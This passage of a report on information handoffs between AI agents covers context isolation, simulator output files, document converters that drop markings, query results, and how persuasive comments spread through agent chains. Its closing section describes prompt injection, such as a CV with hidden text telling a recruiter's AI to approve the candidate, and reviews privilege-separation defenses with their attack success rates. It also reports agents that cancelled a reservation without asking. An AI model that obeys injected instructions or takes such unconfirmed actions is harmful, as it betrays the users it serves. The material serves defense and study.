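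Over 20 calls, the full history would add 40,000 tokens of reading. A 75-token answer in its place adds 1,500, plus the 2,000 that the lookup agent reads once. According to Anthropic, the more important benefit is that irrelevant text no longer takes up the model's attention. The guide recommends isolating a subtask this way when it produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them are irrelevant to the main task, and there are clear criteria for what to extract.

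Many lookups meet those conditions. If the support agent needs to know whether an order is still under warranty, it needs only the date, not the rest of the history. The summarizer doesn't have to guess what will be important because the question is already known. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the plain summaries were written without such a question, and nearly any sentence in a filing could affect an investor's judgement.

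The guide's example is less clear than the warranty case. Its sample code tells the lookup agent to get the "essential details" of the order and doesn't mention the fault. Suppose the order history shows that the customer bought a charger meant for another country. That would explain why the device doesn't work, but a lookup agent without a description of the fault has no reason to include it. Passing along the customer's complaint with the order number would be an easy improvement. The support agent can also use the order number to request more details, provided that it considers the charger a possible cause.

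Anthropic estimates that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It also reports that some teams spent months building these systems before finding that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing software, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic compares their exchanges to a game of telephone and advises developers to divide work by the information each task requires. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for the code's design. Research on Asian and European markets can go to different agents, since neither task requires the pages gathered for the other.

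### Whether long contexts still lower accuracy

The argument for isolation depends partly on how badly extra text affects a model, and this has changed. The standard test used to be a "needle in a haystack", in which the model had to find one sentence in a mass of unrelated text. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that the leading models now pass such tests reliably with more than a million tokens. Warnings based on models failing these tests are therefore out of date.

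Tasks that depend on the whole text were still hard for the models of 2025. In one of them, OOLONG, the model must sort a long list of questions into categories and count them, and almost every line affects the answer. With 131,000 tokens in context, about half of what it can accept, GPT-5 scored 44.0 out of 100. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored 36.0, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40.2 in Claude Code.

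In a harder version, the model has to find pairs of entries that fit a description. A list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs. All three models scored 0.1 on this task with only 32,000 tokens. But the answers are very long lists, so the models may have failed partly because they couldn't write them out, not only because they misread the text.

The researchers varied the length of the text from about 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5's accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell sooner on the harder tasks. So a context length that is harmless for one task can be far too long for another. A 2,000-token order history is unlikely to do much harm by itself, but 50 such lookups in one conversation might.

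The newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also missed facts in the longest reports that Liu and Liu gave it, but it is a cheap model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 are well behind GPT-6 and Opus 5.5, so their scores are better evidence of which tasks suffer than of how much the best current models lose. Context limits have also grown. *Anthropic Context Engineering* puts the limit for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, five times the limit on the Research system's lead agent. Developers can now keep many sources in context that they would once have had to summarize.

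### Reading on demand

An agent can also keep the source outside its context and open parts of it as needed. The simplest way is to delete the text from the context after reading but keep a record that the agent read it. *Anthropic Context Engineering* describes a test in which a biology agent read eight documents of about 40,000 tokens each. Its context grew to 335,279 tokens, 96.3% of them from files.

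Summarising the conversation halfway through reduced the peak to 169,164 tokens. The summary kept the main figures on lifespans but tended to lose obscure details, such as entries in appendix tables. Replacing old file contents with short placeholders reduced the peak to 173,137 tokens, and the agent still had a record of which files it had opened, so it could reread any of them. Placeholders work less well when the agent must compare passages from several documents, because it has to keep reopening them. Each deletion also loses some of the savings from caching.

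Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's system goes further and never gives the model the full text. The software stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model its length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code to examine the text. For a question about 1,000 documents, it might search for a name and print the matching lines. The software shows only the beginning of any long output, so the model can't fill its context by accident.

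The code can also call a language model. If the main model finds 40 promising documents, it can write a loop that sends each one to a helper with the same question and stores the replies in another variable. An ordinary agent has to write each request to a helper separately, which limits it to a few. A loop can cover every slice of the text, or every pair of slices. If each round adds $c$ tokens to a context that can hold $K$, the main model has at most $K/c$ rounds. With GPT-5's limit of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per round, the maximum is 136 rounds, and each round can start any number of helpers.

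The table gives scores out of 100 and, in brackets, the average cost per task. The helpers for GPT-5 were the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Model and method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text in context | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| GPT-5, text summarised as the context fills | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
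| GPT-5, text outside, no helpers | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| GPT-5, text outside, with helpers | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, text in context | 12.0 ($2.03) | 0.0 | 40.2 ($3.43) | 0.1 ($6.75) |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, text in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |

The low scores for text in context in the first two columns are expected, since much of that text didn't fit. On OOLONG, the fairer comparison, keeping the text outside the context and using helpers raised GPT-5's score by 12 points and tripled the cost. Opus 4.1 gained about eight points just from having the text in a file, at less than a third of the cost. With only 50 tasks, some of either gain could be luck.

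The comparison with summaries is the most relevant to handoffs. On the research questions, GPT-5 scored 91.3 when it could search the documents and 70.5 when it worked from summaries. But GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, wrote those summaries to save money. The test with Qwen3-Coder avoids this problem, and the gap there was smaller, with scores of 44.7 for searching and 38.0 for summaries. Searching cost $0.84 per question, while summarising cost $8.98 because the summariser had to read everything. Just having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question, more than the average of $0.99 for GPT-5 and its helpers.

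Searching saves money by skipping text, which is risky when the answer depends on every line. GPT-5 without helpers scored 36.0 on OOLONG, lower than when it had the whole text in context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab observed that a model without helpers had to sort the entries by keywords, whereas helpers could read them line by line. However, when Qwen3-Coder's helpers could call further helpers, its score on questions about code fell from 56.0 to 44.0 at the deepest setting, because it often made errors in the code it wrote and each layer added more. The typical run cost less than putting the text in context, but a few runs went on so long that the average cost was higher.

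The helpers' replies are also a handoff. GPT-5 answers from what GPT-5-mini reports about each slice, just as the lead agent in Research works from its subagents' findings. The difference is that the text is still in the Python session, so GPT-5 can return to a slice and ask a more specific question about it. A developer can lose this advantage with a small design change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample code that applies the recursive idea to summarising, in which the model processes a long text in pieces and the results are combined at the end. If the last call receives only those results, it will not see the condition about the equipment unless every layer of summaries includes it.

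## Which version counts as the original: simulator files and converted documents

Keeping a source in a file, as Anthropic's Research system does with some findings, helps only if the downstream agent opens the right file and the file still holds the information needed for the decision. In one 2026 experiment, agents could open the full output of a simulation but often answered from another file. In another experiment that year, agents read everything they received, but software had already removed the colours and highlights that the question was about.

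### Two files from one simulation

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions about PHREEQC, a program that calculates the chemistry of water. For each question, the agent wrote an input file, ran the simulator, read the result and saved the letter of its answer. Without the simulator, no model got more than 46.2% right, because the options often differ only in the last digit.

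One question asks for the pH of pure water after a little sulphuric acid is added. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. The simulator's report gives the correct value, 2.751. GPT-5.1 had also asked the simulator to write the pH to a second file, where it appears as 2.75065. The agent opened only the second file, cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750.

A missing file would have stopped the agent, but this one opened normally and contained the right quantity. Both files were direct simulator output rather than summaries, and the second was more precise. But the question's author had taken the options from the report.

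The researchers compared six ways of delivering the report.

| Condition | What the agent receives after a simulation |
|---|---|
| Full text | The report, with the middle cut out if it exceeds 100,000 characters |
| Outline | A list of the report's sections and their line numbers, so that the agent can open the lines it wants |
| Search | The file's name and size, and a tool for searching it |
| Outline, report named | The outline and an instruction to answer from the report |
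| Outline, rounding rule | The outline and an instruction to round correctly |
| Hybrid | The full text if it fits within 100,000 characters, otherwise the outline |

When given only the outline, GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% of its runs, GPT-5.1 in 53%, GPT-5.2 in 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 10%.

### Where the right answers were lost

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and search everything the agents had read. For each question with a numeric answer, they asked whether the agent's simulation had printed the correct value (build), whether the agent had then seen it (exposure), and whether, having seen it, the agent chose the matching option (closure). If $p$, $s$ and $c$ are the three rates, then

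$$\text{accuracy}=p\,s\,c+u,$$

where $u$ is the share of questions that the agent got right without seeing the value, for example by choosing the nearest option.

The table applies this to GPT-5.2. The three middle columns show approximate counts per 100 numeric questions, calculated by multiplying the published rates. Accuracy covers all 158 questions.

| Condition | Never opened the report | Computed the value | Also saw it | Also chose it | Closure | Accuracy |
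|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0% | 65 | 63 | 60 | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| Outline | 57% | 67 | 62 | 52 | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| Outline, rounding rule | 55% | 66 | 59 | 48 | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Outline, report named | 0% | 63 | 60 | 59 | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| Hybrid | 5% | 64 | 62 | 59 | 94.9% | 67.9% |

GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often with the outline as with the full text, but it was less likely to choose the right option after seeing that value. Across the three GPT models, the rate of choosing correctly after seeing the right value, called closure, was 94% to 99% with the full text and 82% to 89% in the main outline runs. In 35 cases, GPT-5.2 saw a number that rounds to the right option but matches a wrong one if truncated, and it chose the wrong one 26 times. Sonnet made the same error in 1 of 35 cases.

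Over all runs, the outline lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, though the second difference is not significant after correction for testing five models. A more controlled test showed that the outline did lower GPT-5.2's accuracy. The researchers stopped 131 of its runs just after the first successful simulation and continued each from that point with either the full text or the outline, so the model's earlier computations were the same in both conditions. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% correctly with the full text and 61.8% with the outline.

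GPT-5.4 and the Claude models had no measurable net loss. GPT-5.4 behaved the same way as the other GPT models, but its simulations printed the right value more often with the outline, which offset the loss. A developer who looked only at its final score would have missed the problem.

An earlier benchmark paper, *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), found the same losses and attributed them to weaker models' inability to navigate long reports. For the newer study, the researchers read 30 of the losses by hand, and only one involved opening the wrong section. However, navigation does seem to have hurt Gemini 3 Flash, which ran out of steps on 80 of the 158 questions with the outline and on 33 with the full text.

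### Why naming the report worked

The successful instruction called the report authoritative, told agents to copy its printed value exactly, and warned that their own files held unrounded values that could match a neighbouring option. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 then opened the report every time, and GPT-5.1 nearly every time. Closure rose to about 99% for all three. GPT-5.2 returned to its full-text accuracy, while GPT-5.1 regained about eight points but remained about five points below its full-text accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6%, above the 70.9% and 76.6% of its two full-text runs, so a clearly labelled file worked better for that model than having the text in context.

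The rounding instruction failed, apparently because the models treated cutting a number short as rounding it. In one output, a pH of 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750". The models chose the wrong option in 72% of cases where it matched the opening digits of the longer number, but in only 39% where the two were in different notations, which suggests that they were matching digits from the left. Even after being told not to cut numbers short, GPT-5.2 did so in 17 of 25 cases and GPT-5.1 in 14 of 19.

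Cutting digits accounts for only part of the loss. If the researchers count every answer with cut digits as correct, GPT-5.2's loss shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.8, but GPT-5.1's shrinks only from 10.8 to 8.5. Sometimes an agent answered from its own file, which contained a different quantity, such as a logarithm.

Seeing both versions didn't help the GPT models either. In the 12 cases where GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 had seen both the report's number and a misleading longer one, they answered correctly only three times. Sonnet answered correctly in 32 of 33 such cases. With the instruction, GPT-5.2 almost stopped opening its own files, so the instruction may have worked partly by keeping the other file out of context.

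The hybrid condition had a similar effect without any instruction, because most reports were short enough to show in full. The hybrid suits developers who don't know in advance which of a tool's files is authoritative. GPT-5.2 also read the fewest tokens with the hybrid, averaging 59,700 per question, compared with 61,800 with the outline and 65,700 with the full text. The outline alone used only 6% fewer tokens than the full text, too small a saving to justify its lower accuracy.

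These GPT models are older than the GPT-6 series and ran without a reasoning setting, so newer models may choose better. The questions also made the last digit unusually important, though a pH of 2.75065 would have been accurate enough for many practical purposes. When GPT-5.4 had to fill in a number instead of choosing an option, it still ignored the report for 97 of 145 questions. Its answers were within tolerance 57% of the time when it ignored the report and 65% of the time when it read it.

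A developer can check for the same habit by logging which file the agent read before answering. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends recording which parts of a stored output an agent loaded, though its evidence for the wider practice of keeping output in files is only two practitioners' accounts.

### Documents that lose their markings

The simulator's report was always available to the agents. With office documents, information may be lost before any agent starts work, because a language model usually reads a Word file as text that a converter has extracted.

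*What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) studies requirements that authors marked in red or highlighted. In one example, a staff guide has a red paragraph about suspending employees who submit a form late. A plain-text converter keeps the sentence but drops the colour. The researchers' converter puts a colour tag around the sentence and labels the paragraph as a critical warning.

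They collected 84 real policy documents with 332 marked requirements and 4,192 unmarked ones, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list every requirement the author had singled out. The formatting data in each Word file supplied the correct answers, and a program compared them with the model's list. The score, F1, combines precision $P$ (the share of listed requirements that were marked) with recall $R$ (the share of marked requirements that the model listed):

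$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Converter | F1 | Precision | Unmarked requirements wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.1% |
| docx2python, which keeps formatting as web-page code | 0.586 | 0.797 | 1.0% |
| Docling, a widely used converter | 0.150 | 0.196 | 4.3% |
| Plain text | 0.075 | 0.437 | 0.5% |

The two converters that dropped the markings led to different errors. With Docling's text, the model guessed and listed unmarked requirements four times as often as it did with the researchers' version. With plain text, it found hardly any of the marked requirements but made few false claims. The paper's warning that agents become "confidently wrong" therefore fits Docling's text better than plain text.

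The wording of the requirements gave little help in telling marked ones from unmarked ones. A program trained to separate them by their words would rank a marked requirement above an unmarked one only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five other models did no better with plain text than Opus 4.6.

When the researchers removed one kind of formatting at a time, only colour and highlighting affected the score. Bold, italics and strikethrough made almost no difference. They argue that writers use bold too often for it to signal anything special. That is plausible, but the test can't establish it, because the researchers had counted only red and highlighted requirements as marked.

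About a third of the roughly 6,460 policy documents they scanned contained red text or highlighting, and 10.3% had it on a sentence that imposes an obligation.

### The same pipeline, with and without the markings

Agents in a working system may receive something more processed than converted text, so the researchers ran 68 documents through a longer pipeline. A model extracted rules, warnings and procedures, and software arranged them into a package of files. Every step after the conversion was identical. Opus then answered the same question from the package.

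| Converter | Share of marked requirements' text still in the package | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 0.665 | 0.503 |
| docx2python | 0.634 | 0.258 |
| Docling | 0.607 | 0.084 |

The packages held similar amounts of the required text, but their scores differed by a factor of six. Zhao, Pandey and Misra say that only their own package still recorded which requirements the author had singled out. This is slightly overstated, because docx2python's score shows that some of this information got through. The researchers also designed the extraction step around their own converter's labels, which may have put docx2python at a disadvantage. The comparison with Docling is clearer, because Docling's text had lost the markings before the extraction began.

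A downstream agent could confirm that every sentence in the Docling package matches the converted text and still not know which sentences were red in the original Word file, so re-grounding here means returning to that file.

Keeping the markings roughly doubles the token count compared with plain text but needs no extra model calls. A model may still ignore the markings. With the researchers' version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.358, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 0.164 because it listed very few requirements.

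Converters lose or change other things too. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, found footers in 56% of 1,000 ordinary Word files, and tools that read only the main body drop them. Six of seven spreadsheet tools returned the number stored in a cell instead of the number displayed. In Li's example, the cell stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000 because its format shows amounts in thousands. If the column heading says "thousands of dollars", an agent that gets the stored number might report a billion dollars.

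A single spreadsheet cell can hold a formula, a saved result and a display format, so two ways of reading it can give different numbers without either being a corruption of the other. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "plural ground truth" and notes that the software that prepares the file for a model rarely indicates which version it has passed on.

### A test for an original source

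The definition of an original source as the earliest form of the evidence, before any model rewords it, isn't quite enough to decide which file an agent should open. Both simulator files meet it, and so does text from a converter that works without a model. A more practical test has three parts:

1. No earlier step removed anything the decision needs.
2. It is the version the question refers to.
3. The agent can tell it from derived copies and other versions.

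The simulator's report passed the first two parts, but the GPT models often didn't recognise it as the right file until an instruction named it. The converted policy documents failed the first part, and the text gave the agents no sign that colours were missing.

American evidence law has a counterpart to the second part of the test. Under Rule 1001 in the U.S. Code (2018), any printout of stored data counts as an original if it "accurately reflects the information". By that standard, both simulator files would qualify. But which document is the original can depend on the dispute. A legal text on vLex gives the example of an employee accused of claiming false expenses with photocopied receipts. The photocopies are the originals in that case, because they are what the employee submitted.

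A source can pass all three parts and still be false or written to manipulate its reader, which is a separate problem.

### A scanned contract

Suppose a printed contract lets either side leave with 90 days' notice. Before signing, the parties cross out "90", write "30" above it and initial the change. Software later turns a scan of the contract into searchable text but misses the handwriting. An agent that reads the text will tell its user to give 90 days' notice.

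The text fails the first part of the test. The scan passes if it includes every page and the handwriting is legible. Better text extraction may not solve the problem. In a PDF test by Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 18 of 126 passages existed only as images, and none of the tools recovered any formatting from them. Converting a Word file to plain text can also lose edits that the file records. Of 28 recorded changes, 16 lost the value altogether and 3 kept only the outdated value.

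The signed page is the relevant version for establishing what the parties agreed. The Word file used to print the contract is older and easier to read, but it still lists the notice period as 90 days. The faulty text matters when explaining why an employee gave 90 days' notice, because the employee read it.

To meet the third part, the handoff should point to the page image and label the extracted text as a copy made for searching. The agent can use the text to find the clause, then read the clause in the image. If the agent can't read images, a person should check the clause.

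### The result of a database query

A database can return rows exactly as stored and still leave out one the agent needs. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched that name. When the search returned only the first match, three of the newest models cancelled without asking in 93% to 100% of runs. When it also returned the total number of matches, they never cancelled without asking.

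The models couldn't have done better by reading more carefully, because the search results showed no sign of a second reservation. Showing the total number of matches was often not enough for 36 earlier models, which acted in 54% of runs when they saw one match and the total, compared with 20% when they saw both matches.

A query result therefore passes the first part of the test only if it is complete for the question, and a total count of results lets the agent check that. Including the total is more reliable than hoping the agent will ask for more results. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) found that coding agents never requested a second batch of results in one company's logs, though agents did so in two other sets of logs.

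"How many orders were open on 31 March?" and "How many orders are open?" can need the same query but different states of the database. The Research Data Alliance (2025) recommends keeping timestamped old versions of the data and giving each timestamped query a permanent identifier, so that anyone can run it again on the data as it was. If the database doesn't keep old versions, the saved result is the only evidence of what the upstream agent saw.

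An agent may filter a query result and save its own table, much as the GPT models made their own simulator files. If both tables are called "orders", a later agent may count the wrong one. Storing the query, the time and the total with the original rows makes it easier to tell the two tables apart.

### A web page that has changed

In March, an upstream agent reads a shop's returns policy, notes that customers have 60 days to return items, and passes on the link. In April, the shop changes the limit to 14 days. In May, a downstream agent opens the link to decide whether a customer who bought a coat in March can return it.

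The shop's live page is genuine and complete, but it is the wrong version if the terms at the time of purchase apply. In that case, a downstream agent that goes back to the page may wrongly refuse the return and conclude that the upstream agent made a mistake. For a customer buying a coat in May, the live page is the right version because the March note is out of date.

Adding the date of access to the address shows the agent that the page may have changed, but doesn't recover the old text. According to DataCite's *Citation of dynamic datasets*, a reader who follows a citation with an access date for a changing dataset won't reach the data as cited. The upstream agent needs to save a copy of the page with its address and the time, and the handoff should point to both the copy and the live page and label each.

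The saved copy also has to pass the first part of the test. If the shop has crossed out "60 days" on the page and the agent saves only the text, the copy will show the old limit as if it were current. A screenshot or the page's full code would preserve the strikethrough. If nobody saved a copy, the downstream agent can check the current policy, but it should report the March claim as unverified, not false.

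## Political comments shown to one agent or to all

A document written to persuade can mislead an agent even if it is complete, up to date and clearly labelled. Giving every agent such a document could spread its influence. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) tested this in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, using real comments from a political campaign. They showed the comments to every agent in a chain, only to the first, or to none.

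In the summer of 2025, Taiwanese voters voted on whether to recall 31 opposition legislators and one mayor. All 32 recalls failed. Hsu and colleagues had chains of three agents judge each case. Each agent gave a stance from −3 (strongly oppose the recall) to +3 (strongly support it), a confidence level and a short reason, and the next agent received all three. The researchers rescaled the stances to run from −1 to +1, so one step on the agents' seven-point scale equals a third of a point on the new scale.

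Every agent read the same official evidence, taken from Wikipedia and posts on the officials' own Facebook pages. The comments were ten real posts from the social network Threads, most of which favoured recall. A second set leaned against recall.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models couldn't have memorised the results because their training data ended before the votes, but they are well behind the models of late 2026.

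### Separating the comments from the chain

An agent in a chain may change its answer just because it has heard from another agent. Without any comments, GPT-4.1 opposed the recalls fairly clearly, with an average stance of −0.36, while Gemini was almost neutral at −0.06. Gemini might therefore oppose a recall more strongly after reading GPT-4.1's judgement, even if neither had seen any comments.

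To remove this effect, Hsu and colleagues compared each chain with a matched run that had the same case and the same models in the same order, but no comments. The shift is

$$\delta=\overline{s_{\text{comments}}-s_{\text{no comments}}},$$

where $s$ is an agent's stance and the bar means an average over all matched pairs. Suppose the third agent answers −1 in the run without comments and 0 in the run where the first agent saw them. The shift for that pair is one step, or +0.33.

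Each case had nine chains per condition. Six covered every possible order of the three models, and the other three each used a single model throughout. The table gives the shift at the first agent.

| First agent | Stance without comments | Shift, mostly pro-recall comments | Shift, mostly anti-recall comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.11 | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.36 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
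| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Average | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.07 |

The average shift towards recall was +0.171, about half a step, which cancelled nearly all of the models' initial opposition. Claude went from opposing the recalls on average to supporting them. Gemini's shift could be due to chance, as could every figure in the last column. The anti-recall comments went through a quality filter that the pro-recall ones did not, so the table can't show that the models resist one side's arguments better than the other's.

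A shift is not necessarily an error. Whether an official deserves to lose office has no agreed answer, so Hsu and colleagues measured influence rather than accuracy. If a comment mentioned real misconduct that Wikipedia and the official's Facebook page left out, moving towards recall might have been reasonable. The official evidence wasn't neutral either, since politicians facing a recall presumably defend themselves on their own pages.

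### What the later agents did

When only the first agent saw the pro-recall comments, the shift fell from +0.171 at that agent to +0.105 at the second and +0.078 at the third. More than half of the shift was gone after two handoffs, but the rest was still clearly different from zero. Three agents are too few to tell whether a longer chain would remove it. The anti-recall shift also shrank, from −0.066 to −0.058 and then −0.047.

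When all three agents saw the comments, the second and third agents' stances were a further 0.032 towards recall, about a tenth of a step. This is the only direct test of access to the comments, and its result counts against giving every agent the source. Ten short comments take up very little context, so the reason to hide them is their influence. Anthropic's Research system, by contrast, isolates material mainly to save context.

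Hiding the comments accounts for about 40% of the decline, however. With the comments hidden, the later agents' average shift was +0.091, which is 0.080 below the first agent's. Adding back 0.032 gives about +0.123 when every agent could read the comments, still 0.048 below the first agent's shift. Hsu and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to repeated review. Another possibility is that a predecessor's reasons, which draw partly on the official evidence, reduce the comments' weight in the next agent's context.

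The official evidence may have helped in a different way, by giving each receiver something to compare with the inherited judgement. Hsu and colleagues had recorded each model's own reading of each case, meaning the stance it took from the official evidence alone. In the runs where only the first agent saw comments, the inherited stance conflicted with the receiver's own reading in 366 of 576 handoffs. The receiver changed the stance in 42% of those conflicts and returned exactly to its own reading in 22%. On average, it moved 24% of the way from the inherited stance back to its own reading.

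Suppose an agent that would answer −2 from the official evidence receives a +2. Recovering 24% of the distance would take it to about +1, still on the side of recall. The 24% is an average over many agents that repeated the inherited stance and some that returned fully to the answer they would have given from the evidence. Every handoff included an instruction to treat the earlier judgement as "for reference only" and to judge from the evidence, yet in 58% of the conflicts the receiver kept the inherited stance unchanged.

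Hsu and colleagues describe the correction as proportional to the disagreement, but their figures suggest that it grew more slowly than the disagreement did. The average correction rose from 0.128 when the two stances were one step apart to 0.222 when they were three or more apart, so the gap at least tripled while the correction grew by less than three-quarters. Receivers therefore moved further when the inherited stance was more extreme, but they corrected a smaller share of the difference.

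Receivers were also more likely to repeat an inherited stance when the sender was the same model (76% of conflicts) than when it was a different one (53%), though the gaps were about equally wide. This is a reason to have a different model review a judgement. The benefit for the whole chain is uncertain, because the average downstream shift was +0.116 in single-model chains and +0.079 in mixed chains, and the difference could be due to chance.

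These results don't prove that access to the official evidence caused the return, because every agent had that evidence in every condition and there was no chain without it for comparison. A receiver might also have been returning to its usual answer rather than to its reading of the particular case. For instance, GPT-4.1 opposed recalls in general, so any move back towards opposition would look like a return to the evidence.

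Such defaults can matter in other discussions between agents. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three copies of a model discuss medical diagnoses over several rounds. With Llama 3.1 70B, confidence in the right disease could rise above any agent's starting level, as if something other than their stated opinions were influencing them. The assumption of a fixed pull towards an unstated belief made predictions more accurate for new Llama discussions but less accurate for gpt-oss-20b. A return like the one in the recall chains may therefore depend on the model as well as the evidence.

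### Passing on the stance, the reasons or both

Hsu and colleagues next had each agent pass on only part of its answer. As before, only the first agent saw the comments.

| What the next agent receives | Average drift of the second and third agents |
|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reason | +0.097 |
| Reason only | +0.067 |
| Stance and confidence only | +0.021 |

These figures measure drift from the stance each model takes when given only the official evidence. The shortened handoffs had no matched runs without comments, so some of their drift may come from the chain itself rather than the comments. For the full handoff, drift is similar whether measured from that stance or from matched runs without comments (+0.097 and +0.091).

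The written reason accounted for most of the influence. This influence may have come from its arguments, its wording or a plain statement such as "the recall is justified", which would reveal the stance even with the number removed. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

A GPT-4.1 judge found a specific claim from the comments in only 4.9% of the agents' reasons. The agents that wrote the other 95.1% still shifted by +0.147 on average, and across the cases their reasons were more negative in tone than those from the matched runs. A checker that compares each claim in a handoff with the official evidence could therefore find every claim supported and miss the comments' influence. Rerunning the judgement without the comments, as Hsu and colleagues did, can reveal that influence.

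Dropping the reasons would reduce the influence, but it would also block useful information. Suppose the first agent finds a court ruling that the others don't have. If it passes on only "+2", the next agent can't know about the ruling and will probably rely on its own reading. This would count as resistance under Hsu and colleagues' measure, even though the next agent would be judging without the best evidence in the case.

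Every receiver in the full handoff had both the official evidence and the interpretation, so adding the evidence doesn't cancel the interpretation's effect either. A developer could instead have the receiver judge the evidence before seeing the predecessor's reasons, so that it can compare them with its own answer. Hsu and colleagues didn't try this order. They recommend marking which parts of a handoff a source supports, which would help a receiver check a claim about a court ruling but not detect a change in tone.

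A handoff could also state what else the upstream agent had read. When only the first agent saw the comments, the others had no indication that the comments existed. An agent told that its predecessor had read ten campaign comments might treat that agent's judgement more cautiously, and the warning would take about a dozen words.

### Agents that act without reading untrusted text

The agents in these chains could only give opinions. An agent that can send emails or change files can do more damage if someone misleads it, particularly through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. The system should treat the CV as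 information about the candidate, but a language model has no firm boundary between information and instructions.

Campaign comments can sway an agent without giving it any instructions, but this problem overlaps with prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the deception that fraudsters use on people. Such attacks are as hard to detect as lies, so OpenAI advises developers to limit what a misled agent can do.

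One way is to divide the work so that the agent that can act never reads the untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses a reading agent that can't act and an acting agent that receives only restricted fields from it. A field can hold a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list the developer wrote in advance. An attacker may be able to change the number but can't put a sentence in the field.

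In the shopping agent, the reader gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The acting agent receives the median scores and the number of reviews. In the scheduling agent, the reader turns an email into a list of possible meeting times. The table compares these designs, and a third for repairing software, with agents that read everything.

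| Task | Completed, reads everything | Completed, restricted fields | Attacks that worked, reads everything | Attacks that worked, restricted fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Repairing software | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Scheduling lost nothing because a meeting time fits in a field. The shopping result is weaker evidence that two scores can replace a review, because an agent could probably do well without learning much from the reviews. Success depended on finding a product with the requested features and price, and the reviews were written by a model and added to the product pages by the researchers.

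The loss of fidelity is clearest for software, where the restricted agent solved about 81 of 180 tasks instead of 123. Its reader turned each bug report into a category, an estimate of the repair's size, and a list of files and line numbers. A separate agent wrote three repair plans from these fields and a clean copy of the program, and a judge that had read the report returned only the number of the best plan. Bug reports often explain what the program should have done, but the reader had no field for recording that explanation.

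The file and line numbers point the acting agent to material it can trust. The bug report influences where the agent looks, but the agent reads the program for itself. In a similar design for the recall cases, one agent could read the comments and choose topics from a fixed list, such as voting record or criminal charges. The judging agent would then look up those topics in the official evidence. It would not see the commenters' wording or tone, though a slanted set of comments could still direct it only to damaging topics. The design would also lose any true fact that appeared only in the comments.

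A reader limited to restricted fields can still judge wrongly. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception, and a reader that believes a false review will return a valid but misleading score. The stance in the recall experiment was also a restricted field, a whole number from −3 to +3. It had little effect when passed on without a reason, probably because the receivers had evidence of their own. An acting agent that depends entirely on such a number has no other evidence to check it against.

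Sometimes the acting agent needs to use text without reading it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a reader that finds an email address in an untrusted document and stores it under a label. The acting agent can then tell the software to send a message to the address under that label without seeing the address itself. This works when a value only needs to be copied exactly, but not when a decision depends on what the text means.

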